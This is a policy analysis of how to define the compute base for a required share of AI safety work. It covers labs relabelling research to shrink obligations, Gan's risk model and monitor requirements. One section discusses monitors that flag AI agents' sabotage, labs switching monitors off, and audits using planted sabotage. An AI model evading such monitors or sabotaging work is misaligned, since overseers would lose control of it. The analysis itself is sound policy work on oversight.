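The easiest way for a lab to shrink the base is to call a run exploratory. If the base includes only final runs and the lab records 60 of its 100 training units as exploratory, a 20% obligation drops from 20 units to 8. If the base also includes experiments, it stays at 400 units whatever the lab calls the run.

If the rule ignores small runs, a lab can shrink its base by splitting a large one. A regulator might exempt runs under 30 units to save paperwork. The lab could then divide its 100-unit run into four stages of 25, each continuing from the previous stage's weights, and count none of them. Such an exemption leaves out even more compute when the base includes experiments, because many experiments are small to begin with.

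Erben and colleagues suggest a different exemption, which would spare companies from tracking minor techniques in detail if these together made up less than 20% of training compute. They consider an omission of this size close to the measurement error when compute is being compared with a threshold. But if a floor let companies leave that compute out, a lab with a 400-unit base could omit almost 80 units and cut its obligation by almost 16 units. A lab could also split a run between two companies, so Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer.

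A lab can also avoid much of the training by starting from an existing open model, and Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train that model. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start its count from zero. The California bill had a second threshold for existing models, which covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

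A quarterly floor doesn't need the exception for recent releases, because the lab has already counted the first half of the training in the quarter when it ran. But the floor doesn't cover training done before it takes effect. If it starts in January, the lab can finish a big training run in December and build on the result all year. If that reduces its final training from 100 units a quarter to 10, a 20% floor on final runs requires only 2 units a quarter instead of 20.

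Distillation can shrink a base of final training runs just as much. Suppose a lab spends 90 units of compute training a teacher model it never releases and 10 on a student model it sells. If "final" means "released", the base is 10 units. If it covers any model the company releases or uses, including to produce training data, the base is 100. If the base also includes experiments, the teacher counts under either definition.

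Shifting compute from training to data generation is harder to prevent, because it can simply be good engineering. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company that has largely automated its research will spend 20% of its compute on generating training data. Suppose the example lab cuts its final training from 100 units to 50 and uses the other 50 to generate better data. Data generation is a form of inference inside the company, so the lab records it under internal deployment. Training and experiment compute falls from 400 units to 350, and a 20% obligation falls from 80 to 70.

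The lab's records are accurate, and the new model may be more capable than the one it would otherwise have trained. A drafter can close this gap by adopting the Commission's rule and treating private data generation as part of training. The base is then 460 units before and after the change.

### Whether experiments belong in the base

If a floor is meant to keep safety work in step with capability research, the base should include experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, a base limited to final training runs would have left out about 90% of research and development spending. It would also have excluded all safety experiments. If the base covers both training and experiments, a lab also gains nothing by moving work from one to the other.

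The main difficulty is that experiments have no clear boundary. An agent might spend a night writing code for an experiment and then start a small training run to test it. The training run is clearly an experiment, but the agent's inference could count as either experiment compute or internal deployment. A company might also test two versions of a model on its customers, which serves those customers and is also an experiment.

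Casper and colleagues accept that there will always be grey areas, such as basic research that leads to techniques for later models. They propose that the company explain its choices in an itemized report that others can audit. Basic research is less of a problem for a floor than for a threshold, because the company only has to count it and doesn't have to assign it to a particular model.

Safety experiments also look much like capability experiments. Both often involve training small models, changing one thing at a time and comparing the results, on the same chips and with much of the same code. Under a 20% floor on training plus experiments, the example lab could make up its 55-unit shortfall by relabelling one fifth of its other 275 units of experiments as safety work. Erben and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both warn that the two kinds of work are often hard to tell apart.

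But leaving experiments out of the base wouldn't solve this, because the lab's real safety experiments would stop counting along with the fake ones. The remedy has to change what counts as safety work, through written justifications or the publication rule that the AI Futures Project proposes.

A workable definition of the base might be "all compute the developer uses to train models, to test ways of building or training them, or to generate training data that is not public, whether or not it keeps the results". The rule should explicitly include safety work and runs of any size. This definition still leaves out most of the compute that agents use to plan experiments and write their code. If better planning lets the example lab get the same results with 40 fewer units of experiment compute, its 20% obligation falls by 8 units, even though its research is moving just as fast.

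## Counting all compute, including customer inference

The broadest base counts all the computing the company's chips do in a quarter, from training runs to answering customers' questions. The company no longer has to decide whether an agent's planning is an experiment or internal deployment, because the total includes both. The example lab's base is 1,000 units, so a 20% floor requires 200 units of safety work.

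When the base is all compute, a company cannot lower its safety obligation by labeling research as customer inference. When the example lab booked 100 units of data generation as customer inference, its obligation fell from 110 units to 90 with research compute as the base, but with all compute as the base it is 200 units either way. The lab can still relabel capability research as safety work.

Outsiders can also estimate total compute without knowing what any particular chip was doing. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives it as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A regulator could compare a reported total with figures like these, although they don't show how much of the power went to research.

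### When customer demand changes

The drawback is that the safety obligation now depends on how much customers use the company's models.

| Change at the example lab | All compute | 20% of all compute | 20% of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 200 | 110 |
| Paying customers double, from 350 units to 700 | 1,350 | 270 | 110 |
| Paying customers halve, to 175 units | 825 | 165 | 110 |
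| A more efficient model serves the same paying customers with 40% less compute | 860 | 172 | 110 |
| The lab moves 100 units from customers to capability research | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

If paying customers double their use, the lab must do 70 more units of safety work even though its research hasn't changed. If they instead move half their use to a competitor, it must do 35 fewer. The last row is more worrying because the lab has expanded capability research by a fifth, yet a floor on all compute requires no extra safety work.

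It makes sense for safety work to grow somewhat with customer use, because more use means more chances for misuse and more conversations to monitor. But many supporters of a floor worry most that a company will build a model it can't control, and that risk depends more on research than on sales. Suppose two labs each use 550 units of compute for research. One also uses 450 units to serve customers, while the other keeps its models private. Under a floor of 20 percent of all compute, the first owes 200 units of safety work and the second only 110, although the second is probably no safer and outsiders know less about what it is building.

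For the company, the floor works like a tax on serving customers. At 20%, each unit of customer inference requires another quarter of a unit of safety compute. That could make a young company lose money on its sales while barely affecting a mature one. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of Anthropic's accounts, the company spent $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026 serving customers who paid it $16.29 billion, a margin of about 85% after serving costs. Adding a quarter to those costs would have reduced the margin to about 82%. A year earlier, it spent $1.02 billion to earn $1.16 billion, and the same addition would have turned a 12% margin into a loss of about 10% of revenue.

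Demand can also raise the obligation faster than a safety team can use the compute. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan, and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A 20% floor on compute spending would therefore have risen from about $1.1 billion to nearly $2 billion in three months. Revenue rose by only about half, to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss to short-term compute purchases, which Anthropic makes when demand exceeds the capacity it ordered in advance, usually at a higher price per unit.

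Safety researchers would struggle to find good uses for that much extra compute so quickly, and the company would be tempted to relabel other work as safety. A drafter could smooth the increase by averaging the base over the latest four quarters. When the example lab's paying customers double, its average base is 1,087.5 units in the first quarter, so it must provide 217.5 units then and doesn't reach 270 until the fourth. But averaging weakens the floor for any company that grows steadily. If total compute doubles every six months, the four-quarter average is only about 64% of current use, so a 20% floor requires only about 13% of current use.

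### How labs divide their compute

The gap between the two bases depends on how much compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch took the research and development figure from press reports and derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. It calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

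Gan cites Epoch estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. That implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, of which research and development would be about $8.5 billion.

Stronger evidence on Anthropic came on 26 October 2026 from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Gan calculates from the accounts in it that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, so Epoch's estimate of 40% for 2025 was slightly high.

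| Company and period | Customers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 25% | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch's estimate) | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (registration statement) | at most 38%, paying customers only | at least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (registration statement) | at most 27%, paying customers only | at least 73% |
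| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 95% |

The last two rows use spending figures that Epoch collected from the companies' share-sale documents. At Z.ai, including customer inference would hardly have changed the base.

The 73% for Anthropic covers free users, who belong with customer inference, and staff use of the company's models, as well as training and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, or 7% of compute spending. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use together, which is the closest estimate of research compute that the accounts allow.

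Free use seems to have cost Anthropic relatively little. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that the company's projected margin for 2025 was 50% on paying users and 47% with free users included. On projected revenue of $4.7 billion, the difference is about $140 million. The cost of free use would probably be much larger at OpenAI, because so many people use ChatGPT without paying.

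Internal use is harder to separate because it includes both models that run experiments and models that help the sales team write emails. A drafter who puts all internal deployment in the research base can ignore the difference, but measuring how much compute goes to capability research requires separating the two.

The two largest companies in the table have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters to about half in a year. Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later, even though its revenue grew 14-fold. No single rate would have converted a floor on research compute into a floor on all compute for both companies. To match a floor of 20% of research compute, a floor on all compute would have had to fall from about 15% to 10% at OpenAI and rise from about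 10% to 13% at Anthropic.

### Who gives up the compute

When chips are scarce, extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan models which source reduces risk more for each unit of service that customers lose. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In the main version, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and no capability milestone can arrive more than 12 months late.

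Gan assumes the risk numbers. He takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance to 40%.

Capability research continues at the same pace if the compute comes from customer inference. Taking it from research slows progress, but less than proportionally, because Gan assumes that the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. A lab that halves its research share works at about 71% of its former pace. Since its total compute keeps growing, it finishes only 4.1 months late.

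This delay lets safety researchers learn more before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each existing model for longer. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it reaches its endpoint.

Gan compares the two sources at a point where customers have already given up as much service as the regulator allows. Safety then has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%, and the assumed chance of catastrophe has fallen from 75% to 57.7%. The table shows the effect of moving a little more compute into safety from each source, scaled so that the effect of taking it from customers is 1.

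| Source of the extra safety compute | Reduction in risk | Lost service, if customers can use all the chips research frees at the end | Lost service, if they can't use any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capability research | 1.25 | 1.68 | 0.94 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, taking compute from research reduces risk by 25% more than taking it from customers but loses 68% more service, so taking it from customers loses less service for each unit of risk reduction. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, taking compute from research reduces risk more and loses less service. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends. This threshold describes future demand and is not a recommended share for anyone.

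The answer also depends on the share of compute that capability research starts with. If that share is 50%, giving up one percentage point delays the finish by 0.11 months. If it is 65%, the delay is 0.09 months. Above a starting share of about 64%, taking compute from research delays the finish less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Below 42%, taking it from customers causes less delay, even if they could never use more than they do now.

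Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts for 2026 and concludes that capability research should give up the compute, because the 73% outside paying customers is above 64%. The accounts don't quite support this conclusion, because removing up to 7% for free users and about 4% for safety work leaves roughly 62%, some of which is ordinary office use. However, the figures for paying and free customers are upper limits, so the true research share could be higher. Gan accepts that a share below 64% is possible.

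A bigger weakness is the assumed value of customer services. Gan lets value grow with the square root of the amount of service, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the fourth root instead, the threshold rises from 63.5% to 240%, and research should always contribute. If value grows with the three-quarters power, the threshold falls to 43%, and customer services should contribute even when they can't use any freed chips. These results depend too heavily on the assumed curve for a drafter to rely on them. The model is more useful as a list of what a regulator would need to find out, starting with how much customers would miss the service.

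Gan also finds that a constant percentage allocates safety compute at the wrong times. The best schedule that takes its safety compute from customers starts with more than a third of compute going to safety and drops to 5% by the halfway point in capability. It reduces the assumed risk to 51%, compared with 57.7% for a constant share that takes the same amount from customers. Early safety work is valuable in this model because it provides protection at every later stage, and in the main version it never becomes outdated.

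The AI Futures Project also sees a problem with constant percentages, but for nearly the opposite reason. Limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute adds time mostly at low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, however, cuts to research work best early, because they delay every later AI model. The disagreement depends largely on how much researchers can learn from today's models about controlling much stronger ones.

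### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tests what happens when safety research makes models more capable. In these tests, a unit of compute spent on safety raises capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research, the same fraction the AI Futures Project assumed. The regulator must choose constant shares before learning how safety research works. Gan measures how much higher the risk is than it would be under the best choice made with full knowledge.

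Without this spillover, the regulator's choice comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best one. With it, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

Spillover itself adds little risk. In one comparison with the same compute shares, it raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.05% to 58.68%. The difference arises because research finishes sooner, so customers get better models earlier and lose less service overall. A regulator who knew this could move more compute into safety without exceeding the limit on lost service, so in the model, spillover is a reason to require more safety compute.

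The AI Futures Project would do the opposite, keeping the floor near 5% until safety compute seems to produce little capability progress. This is probably wiser for a real floor. Gan assumes that the regulator knows how the lab uses every chip, and that each unit of safety compute contributes fully to safety as well as helping capability. But a company that relabels capability research as safety work helps capability without contributing to safety.

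### Meeting the floor at customers' expense

A floor on all compute doesn't have to reduce capability research. At 25%, the example lab needs 250 units of compute for safety work, 210 more than it uses now. It could take all 210 from customer inference.

| Rule and source of the extra safety work | Capability research | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 510 | 40 | 450 |
| 25% of research compute, taken from capability research | 412.5 | 137.5 | 450 |
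| 25% of all compute, taken from customers | 510 | 250 | 240 |
| 25% of all compute, taken from capability research | 300 | 250 | 450 |
| 25% of all compute, with a 70% customer minimum | 50 | 250 | 700 |

In the third row, the floor could even speed up capability research. If a fifth of safety compute works as capability compute, the lab's effective capability compute rises from 518 units to 560. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capability research would go about 4% faster.

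Anthropic's behaviour gives some reason to take this objection seriously. The company has said that customers want more compute than it can supply, yet it keeps most of its compute for other uses. Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn from customers. A company with those priorities might cut service to customers first.

But cutting service to customers would be very expensive. In the first half of 2026, every dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. If safety work already took about 4% of its compute spending, a 20% floor on all compute would have required about $1.4 billion more for safety. Taking that amount from customer service would have cut the compute serving customers by 60% and, at average prices, revenue by nearly $10 billion. Renting enough extra chips to comply would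 instead have cost about $1.8 billion.

Gan's model leaves out this option because it fixes the supply of compute. A profitable lab would probably rent the chips if it could find them, and Anthropic found $5 billion of short-term compute in one quarter. If every lab had to comply at once, there might not be enough chips to rent, and customers could still lose out.

A customer minimum is the most direct protection. The 70% minimum in the AI Futures Project's example does much more than protect existing customers, since it gives them another 250 units and cuts the lab's capability research by 90%. A minimum of 45% is enough to keep customers at their current level. The 210 units then have to come from capability research, which drops from 510 units to 300. If f is the safety floor and g is the customer minimum, both as fractions of all compute, capability research can take at most 1 − f − g.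 Setting both minimums therefore also caps capability research, and drafters should consider that cap when they choose the numbers.

The customer minimum also restores the incentive to label research as customer inference. Under a 45% minimum, the lab could record 100 units of capability research as customer inference, cut actual customer inference to 350 units, and still appear to comply. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers' use.

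Adding research compute as a second base protects customers less. Suppose safety work must be at least 25% of all compute and also at least one third of research compute. If the lab keeps its 510 units of capability research, it needs 255 units of safety work, and it can still take the extra 215 from customers. The second floor matters when the lab wants to expand capability research. If the lab moved another 100 units from customers to capability research, it would need 50 more units of safety work under both floors, but no more under the floor on all compute alone.

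## Compute that models use inside the company

The example lab's own models use 150 units of compute a quarter inside the company. This is inference, just like a customer's chat, but most of it helps build the next model. A drafter therefore can't separate research from service by distinguishing training from inference.

That separation used to work reasonably well, because a company finished training a model before running it for customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that today's AI laws also assume that development comes before use, an assumption inherited from product regulation.

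Frontier labs no longer follow that order. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which describes staff using several snapshots of the model (copies saved partway through training) while late-stage training was still under way. Reinforcement learning also combines training and inference in a single job, because the model has to make attempts before it can learn from them.

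A rule that treated all inference as service would count 600 of the example lab's 1,000 units that way, even though a quarter of those 600 are the lab's own internal work.

### What models do inside a company

| Internal use | Does it belong in a research base? | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Making reinforcement learning attempts and training data | Yes | Job logs that link each batch of outputs to the training run or dataset that used it |
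| Writing code | Yes, if the code helps build, train or test models | The agent's session log, matched to the history of the code it changed |
| Running experiments as agents | Yes | The agent's session log and a list of the jobs it started |
| Grading and evaluating models | Yes | Evaluation logs that name the model and show how the company used the scores |
| Monitoring other models | Yes, or on a line of its own | Monitor logs that name the agent each monitor watched |
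| Office work | Not strictly, but it's simpler to include it | Usage by staff account and department |

A lab can log reinforcement learning attempts either as part of a training run or as internal deployment. This choice doesn't matter if the base is research compute, but if the base is training plus experiments, attempts logged as internal deployment could be left out of the base unless the rule explicitly includes them.

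Coding work is harder to sort because one agent might improve the training software in the morning and fix the billing page in the afternoon. The chip logs look the same for both jobs, so an auditor has to see which code the agent changed. Some code also serves both research and products. If an agent finds a way to run models with half the compute, both customers and the researchers who use the same models benefit. It makes sense to count that work as research.

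Agents that run experiments can do safety work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This is only one project, but it shows why a floor should include agents' compute. If the base excluded internal deployment, a lab would get no credit for work like this.

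Office work, such as drafting contracts or sorting job applications, isn't research. But if a rule excludes it, a company can classify almost any agent with a vague job description as office work. Suppose office work takes 10 of the example lab's 150 internal units. Keeping it in the base adds only 2 units to a 20% obligation, which is worth it to avoid arguing about each agent.

Some internal model use is part of serving the company's users. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk as saying that Grok, his company xAI's model, would read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to match users with content. Grok would do this without a user's request, and researchers don't need the results, so a company that runs a large social network might reasonably want to count such work separately.

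### How laws and proposals define internal use

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Separate provisions cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and they must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't define "internal use" or "extensively". New York's RAISE Act has the same gap, according to Kwon and Casper.

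A regulator can learn from a risk summary what might go wrong without learning how many chips the company's agents use. "Extensively" would also be a poor test for a floor, because a company could spread its 150 units over ten models and argue that it uses none of them extensively.

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment is unsettled. Kwon and Casper think several of its provisions suggest it does, since a company can put a system into service for its "own use". Pistillo considers the question open and finds that the code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the Act, refers only indirectly to internal deployment for AI research. The code does list the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

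The Act's exemptions would be especially awkward for a floor, because a drafter who borrowed their language would exclude much of the compute that a research base is meant to include. One exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in full in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

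Some US state laws and bills define "deploy" simply as "use". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this wording is broad enough to cover internal use. That may help a regulator who wants authority over internal models, but a definition that covers use by both staff and customers can't separate research compute from compute that serves customers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, follows California in limiting "deploy" to third parties. It would require companies to explain how they decide whether to "internally utilize" a model, but its definitions don't include that phrase. Its definition of "AI-related development expenditures" is a better starting point than its definition of deployment. It covers money a company spends on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company accounts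 for it. Spending on an agent that writes training code would probably count as "development", even though the agent's work is inference. Much of a lab's safety work would also count, as security or evaluation. However, the bill uses this total only to decide which companies are large enough to regulate, and it counts dollars rather than chip-hours.

Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on some models that a company uses only internally. According to Fist and colleagues, these include models that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research. The requirement depends on what a model can do, so the reports wouldn't show how much the company uses it.

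The closest match is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The paper uses "deployment" for both internal and external use. Under its blueprint, companies would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories, one of which is "safety, evaluation, and oversight". The regulator would write the measurement rules and could examine internal records that companies would have to keep. A floor could reuse much of this, but it would also need figures for the compute used in less autonomous work, such as an engineer asking a model to fix a few lines of code.

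Fist and colleagues suggest that companies voluntarily publish a breakdown that resembles a research base even more closely. It separates pre-training (the main run), reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, research that isn't training (including synthetic data and the design of experiments), and commercial inference. The list has no obvious place for monitoring or office work.

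Companies' own definitions can exclude internal work that uses released models. Pistillo quotes Meta's, which covers "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel". If a floor used that definition, a model's internal compute would leave the base on the day the company released the model. Suppose the example lab's research agents use 40 units a quarter on an unreleased model. If the lab released the model and the agents carried on with the same work, its 20% obligation would fall by 8 units.

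As written, none of these definitions would work for counting compute. Most determine whether a company must assess or report on a model, while a floor requires classifying individual compute jobs, including many that use the same model.

A simpler approach is to define customer inference narrowly and count everything else. For example:

"Customer inference is running a model to answer a request from someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate any of the company's models. All other inference by or for the company is research compute."

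The exception adapts a clause in SB 53, under which giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a frontier model isn't deployment. This approach also requires the company to prove outside use, which is the better recorded kind. Kwon and Casper describe outside access as metered and logged, through defined interfaces, whereas staff can have much looser access. If the company can't show that an outsider made a request, the compute stays in the base. Grok's work on posts and videos would then count as research unless the rule gave it a separate line.

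### Recording research as customer service

The easiest way to move internal work out of the base is to call it product testing. Suppose research agents at the example lab do 60 units of work, writing code and generating training data, and the lab records it as testing for a future product. None of the 60 units are in its safety count.

| | Before | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 150 | 90 |
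| Research compute | 550 | 490 |
| 20% obligation | 110 | 98 |
| Safety count | 40 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 70 | 58 |
| Reported safety share | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The lab has saved itself 12 units of safety work without changing what any agent does.

The label is hard to challenge because it's partly true. Staff find a new model's faults when they use it in their daily work, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes the early snapshots as intended for both internal use and evaluation. An auditor could instead check where the output went. If the agents' code is now part of the lab's training software, the session was research, even if the lab also learned other things from it. Under the definition suggested above, the auditor wouldn't need to check, because no outsider made the request.

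The AI Futures Project warned that a lab could also have a customer generate data and hand it back. The lab's records would show a customer making requests and paying for them.

The arrangement can also be profitable. Suppose the example lab sells 50 units to a data company for $75 million and buys the resulting dataset for $80 million. The $5 million difference is the data company's fee. The lab's 20% obligation falls by 10 units, which saves it $10 million at the earlier budget example's $1 million per unit. The lab comes out $5 million ahead and can report $75 million in revenue. An auditor who saw only the chip logs would probably miss this, but one who compared the lab's largest customers with its data suppliers would find the data company on both lists.

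Training on customer logs is different because it needn't move any compute. If a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet and the lab later trains on the conversation, the lab has gained data from a request it would have answered anyway. But the lab could get around the floor by steering customers toward work it would otherwise do itself. For instance, it could offer free coding agents to anyone who lets it train on their sessions, and choose which tasks are free. If those sessions replaced the lab's 60 units of internal data generation, research compute would fall to 490 units and the obligation to 98, just as with the relabelled agents, even though outsiders made every request.

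### What the two bans would cost

The AI Futures Project proposed its bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customer data to protect its customer minimum. The bans would also protect a floor on research compute. The second ban also covers any other data the company retains from serving customers. The group thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough for enforcement if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer to also have auditors inside the company.

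The ban on purchases would be a small burden for a lab that buys little outside data. The example lab could bring the data company's 50 units back in-house, where they would add 10 units to its obligation, as they should. But it would lose access to outside specialists, such as a company that builds realistic medical cases used to train models.

Enforcing the ban could cost more than complying with it. Contractors who are supposed to write examples by hand may use a chatbot, and a collection of web pages will contain text that models wrote. A strict ban would make the lab responsible for detecting all such text. If the ban covered only data that the lab knew a model had generated, suppliers would have a reason not to tell it. A narrower rule could forbid a lab from buying data made with its own models. That would stop the round trip described above, but a lab could still buy data made with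 a competitor's model, and it would be unclear which lab should count the compute used to make that data.

The ban on customer data would have bigger drawbacks. Companies learn where their products fail by seeing how people use them, and staff can't anticipate every mistake that millions of users will run into. As written, the ban would also hurt safety work, because it would cover real attempts to misuse a model, which are some of the best material for training the classifiers that block such attempts. A drafter could exempt classifiers that only detect misuse, since they are of little use for AI research. The ban would benefit customers who don't want a company to train on their conversations.

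Dean and Larsen's alternative is to allow the training but count the customer inference behind it as capability work. It's hard to decide how much to count. Suppose the example lab trains on a tenth of its customers' conversations, which took 45 of the 450 customer units. Counting them raises research compute from 550 to 595 units and a 20% obligation from 110 to 119. But if the lab searched all the conversations to find that tenth, the European Commission's treatment of synthetic data, which includes discarded samples, would suggest counting all 450 units. The obligation would then be 200, which is clearly too much because customers would have used nearly all of that compute anyway.

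How much a rule should restrict customer data depends on the rule's purpose. The AI Futures Project's customer minimum is meant to slow capability research. Customer data can speed up that research even if no compute has moved, so the ban fits that purpose. A floor meant only to keep safety work in proportion to research doesn't need to be as strict. It could count free or discounted use that the company offers in exchange for training data, without restricting ordinary logs.

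The bans also have gaps. The group itself worries that companies could generate large amounts of data before a pause and save it for later. Neither ban affects the 60 units of product testing, because that scheme involves no outside company or customer data.

### Whether monitoring counts as safety work

Monitors are models that watch other models, for example by reading an agent's commands and flagging any that look like sabotage. Suppose 30 of the example lab's 150 internal units run monitors, and the lab has never counted those units as safety. If it starts counting them, its safety total rises from 40 units to 70, and its reported safety share of research compute rises from 7.3% to 12.7%, even though nobody has done any new work.

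The lab could defend the new figure because monitoring makes its models less likely to cause harm. The AI Futures Project lists better monitoring among the reasons why some safety research needs a lot of compute. Fist and colleagues point to recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. A floor that gave no credit for monitoring could make this worse, because the lab could reach the same 12.7% by switching off its monitors and giving their 30 units to safety researchers.

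The argument against credit is that monitoring is a cost of running agents, much as guards are a cost of running a bank. It protects the company from the models it has now, but may teach researchers little about how to make stronger ones safe. It also grows automatically with the work it watches. If a lab uses *r* units of monitoring for each unit of agent work, monitoring makes up this share of the two together:

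*r* / (1 + *r*)

If a lab uses one unit of compute on monitoring for every four units of agent work, monitoring makes up exactly 20% of the combined total. A lab with a 20% floor could expand its research agents indefinitely without needing more safety research. If the example lab added 100 units of capability research by agents and 25 units of monitoring, its obligation would rise from 110 units to 135 and its safety count from 70 to 95. The shortfall would stay at 40 units, although the lab would be doing much more capability research and no more safety research.

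A drafter has three options, which give the following results for the lab's existing 30 units.

| Treatment of monitoring | Safety count | Base | Share | Shortfall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 70 | 550 | 12.7% | 40 |
| Operating cost, kept in the base | 40 | 550 | 7.3% | 70 |
| Separate line, outside both count and base | 40 | 520 | 7.7% | 64 |

Reporting monitoring on a separate line is probably the best choice for a floor meant to fund research. It stops the company from meeting the floor with routine monitoring, without requiring extra safety work for each monitor it runs. ARI's "safety, evaluation, and oversight" category already separates this kind of work from other research. A floor would have to split that category further to distinguish running monitors from developing better ones, which would still count as safety research.

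A separate line for monitoring doesn't remove the temptation to switch monitors off, so monitoring needs its own requirement. Compute would be a poor measure, because a lab that switched to a monitor twice as efficient would seem to be doing half as much monitoring. A rule could instead set the share of agents' work that monitors must check and require tests of how often they catch sabotage that auditors have planted. ARI's blueprint includes a similar measure for human review, the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines.

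The new line would also give labs another way to shrink the base. A model that reads an agent's code for signs of sabotage will also find ordinary bugs, and a model that grades reinforcement learning attempts can look much like a monitor. The difference is that a monitor's warning stops an agent or alerts a person, while a grader's score is used in training. If the lab trains on the output, the compute belongs in the research base. In its separate proposal to limit which models can do AI research, the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt monitoring, but would drop the exemption if it made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

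Classifiers that screen customers' requests run as part of customer inference, so if the base is research compute, they fall outside it and can't be counted as safety compute. If the base is all compute, they raise the same question as internal monitors, and a separate line would work for them too.

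## Counting researchers and AI agents

The example lab employs 400 research staff, and 30 of them (7.5%) work on safety. A labor floor sets a minimum for that share, as a compute floor does for chips. To meet a 20% floor with its current headcount, the lab would need 80 safety staff. It could move 50 people over from other research, or it could hire about 63 new safety staff, more than 50 because each new hire also enlarges the base.

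### Four ways to count staff

Headcount is the number of people employed on a given day. It's easy to check, but it counts someone who spends one afternoon a week on safety as a whole safety researcher. Suppose a lab has 400 staff, of whom 30 work full time on safety and another 100 each spend a tenth of their time on it. By headcount, the lab has 130 safety staff, or 32.5% of the total. In full-time equivalents, those 100 people add only 10 to the original 30, so the safety share is 10%.

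The OECD's Frascati Manual, which national statistics offices follow when they measure research, defines the unit this way:

full-time equivalent = hours spent on research ÷ hours in a normal full-time job

Both figures cover the same period, usually a year. Someone who spends 30% of a normal year on research counts as 0.3, and a full-time researcher who stays for six months counts as 0.5. Nobody can count as more than one. If a floor applied the same rule to each quarter, a lab that hired 50 safety researchers in the last week of a quarter would get credit for about four.

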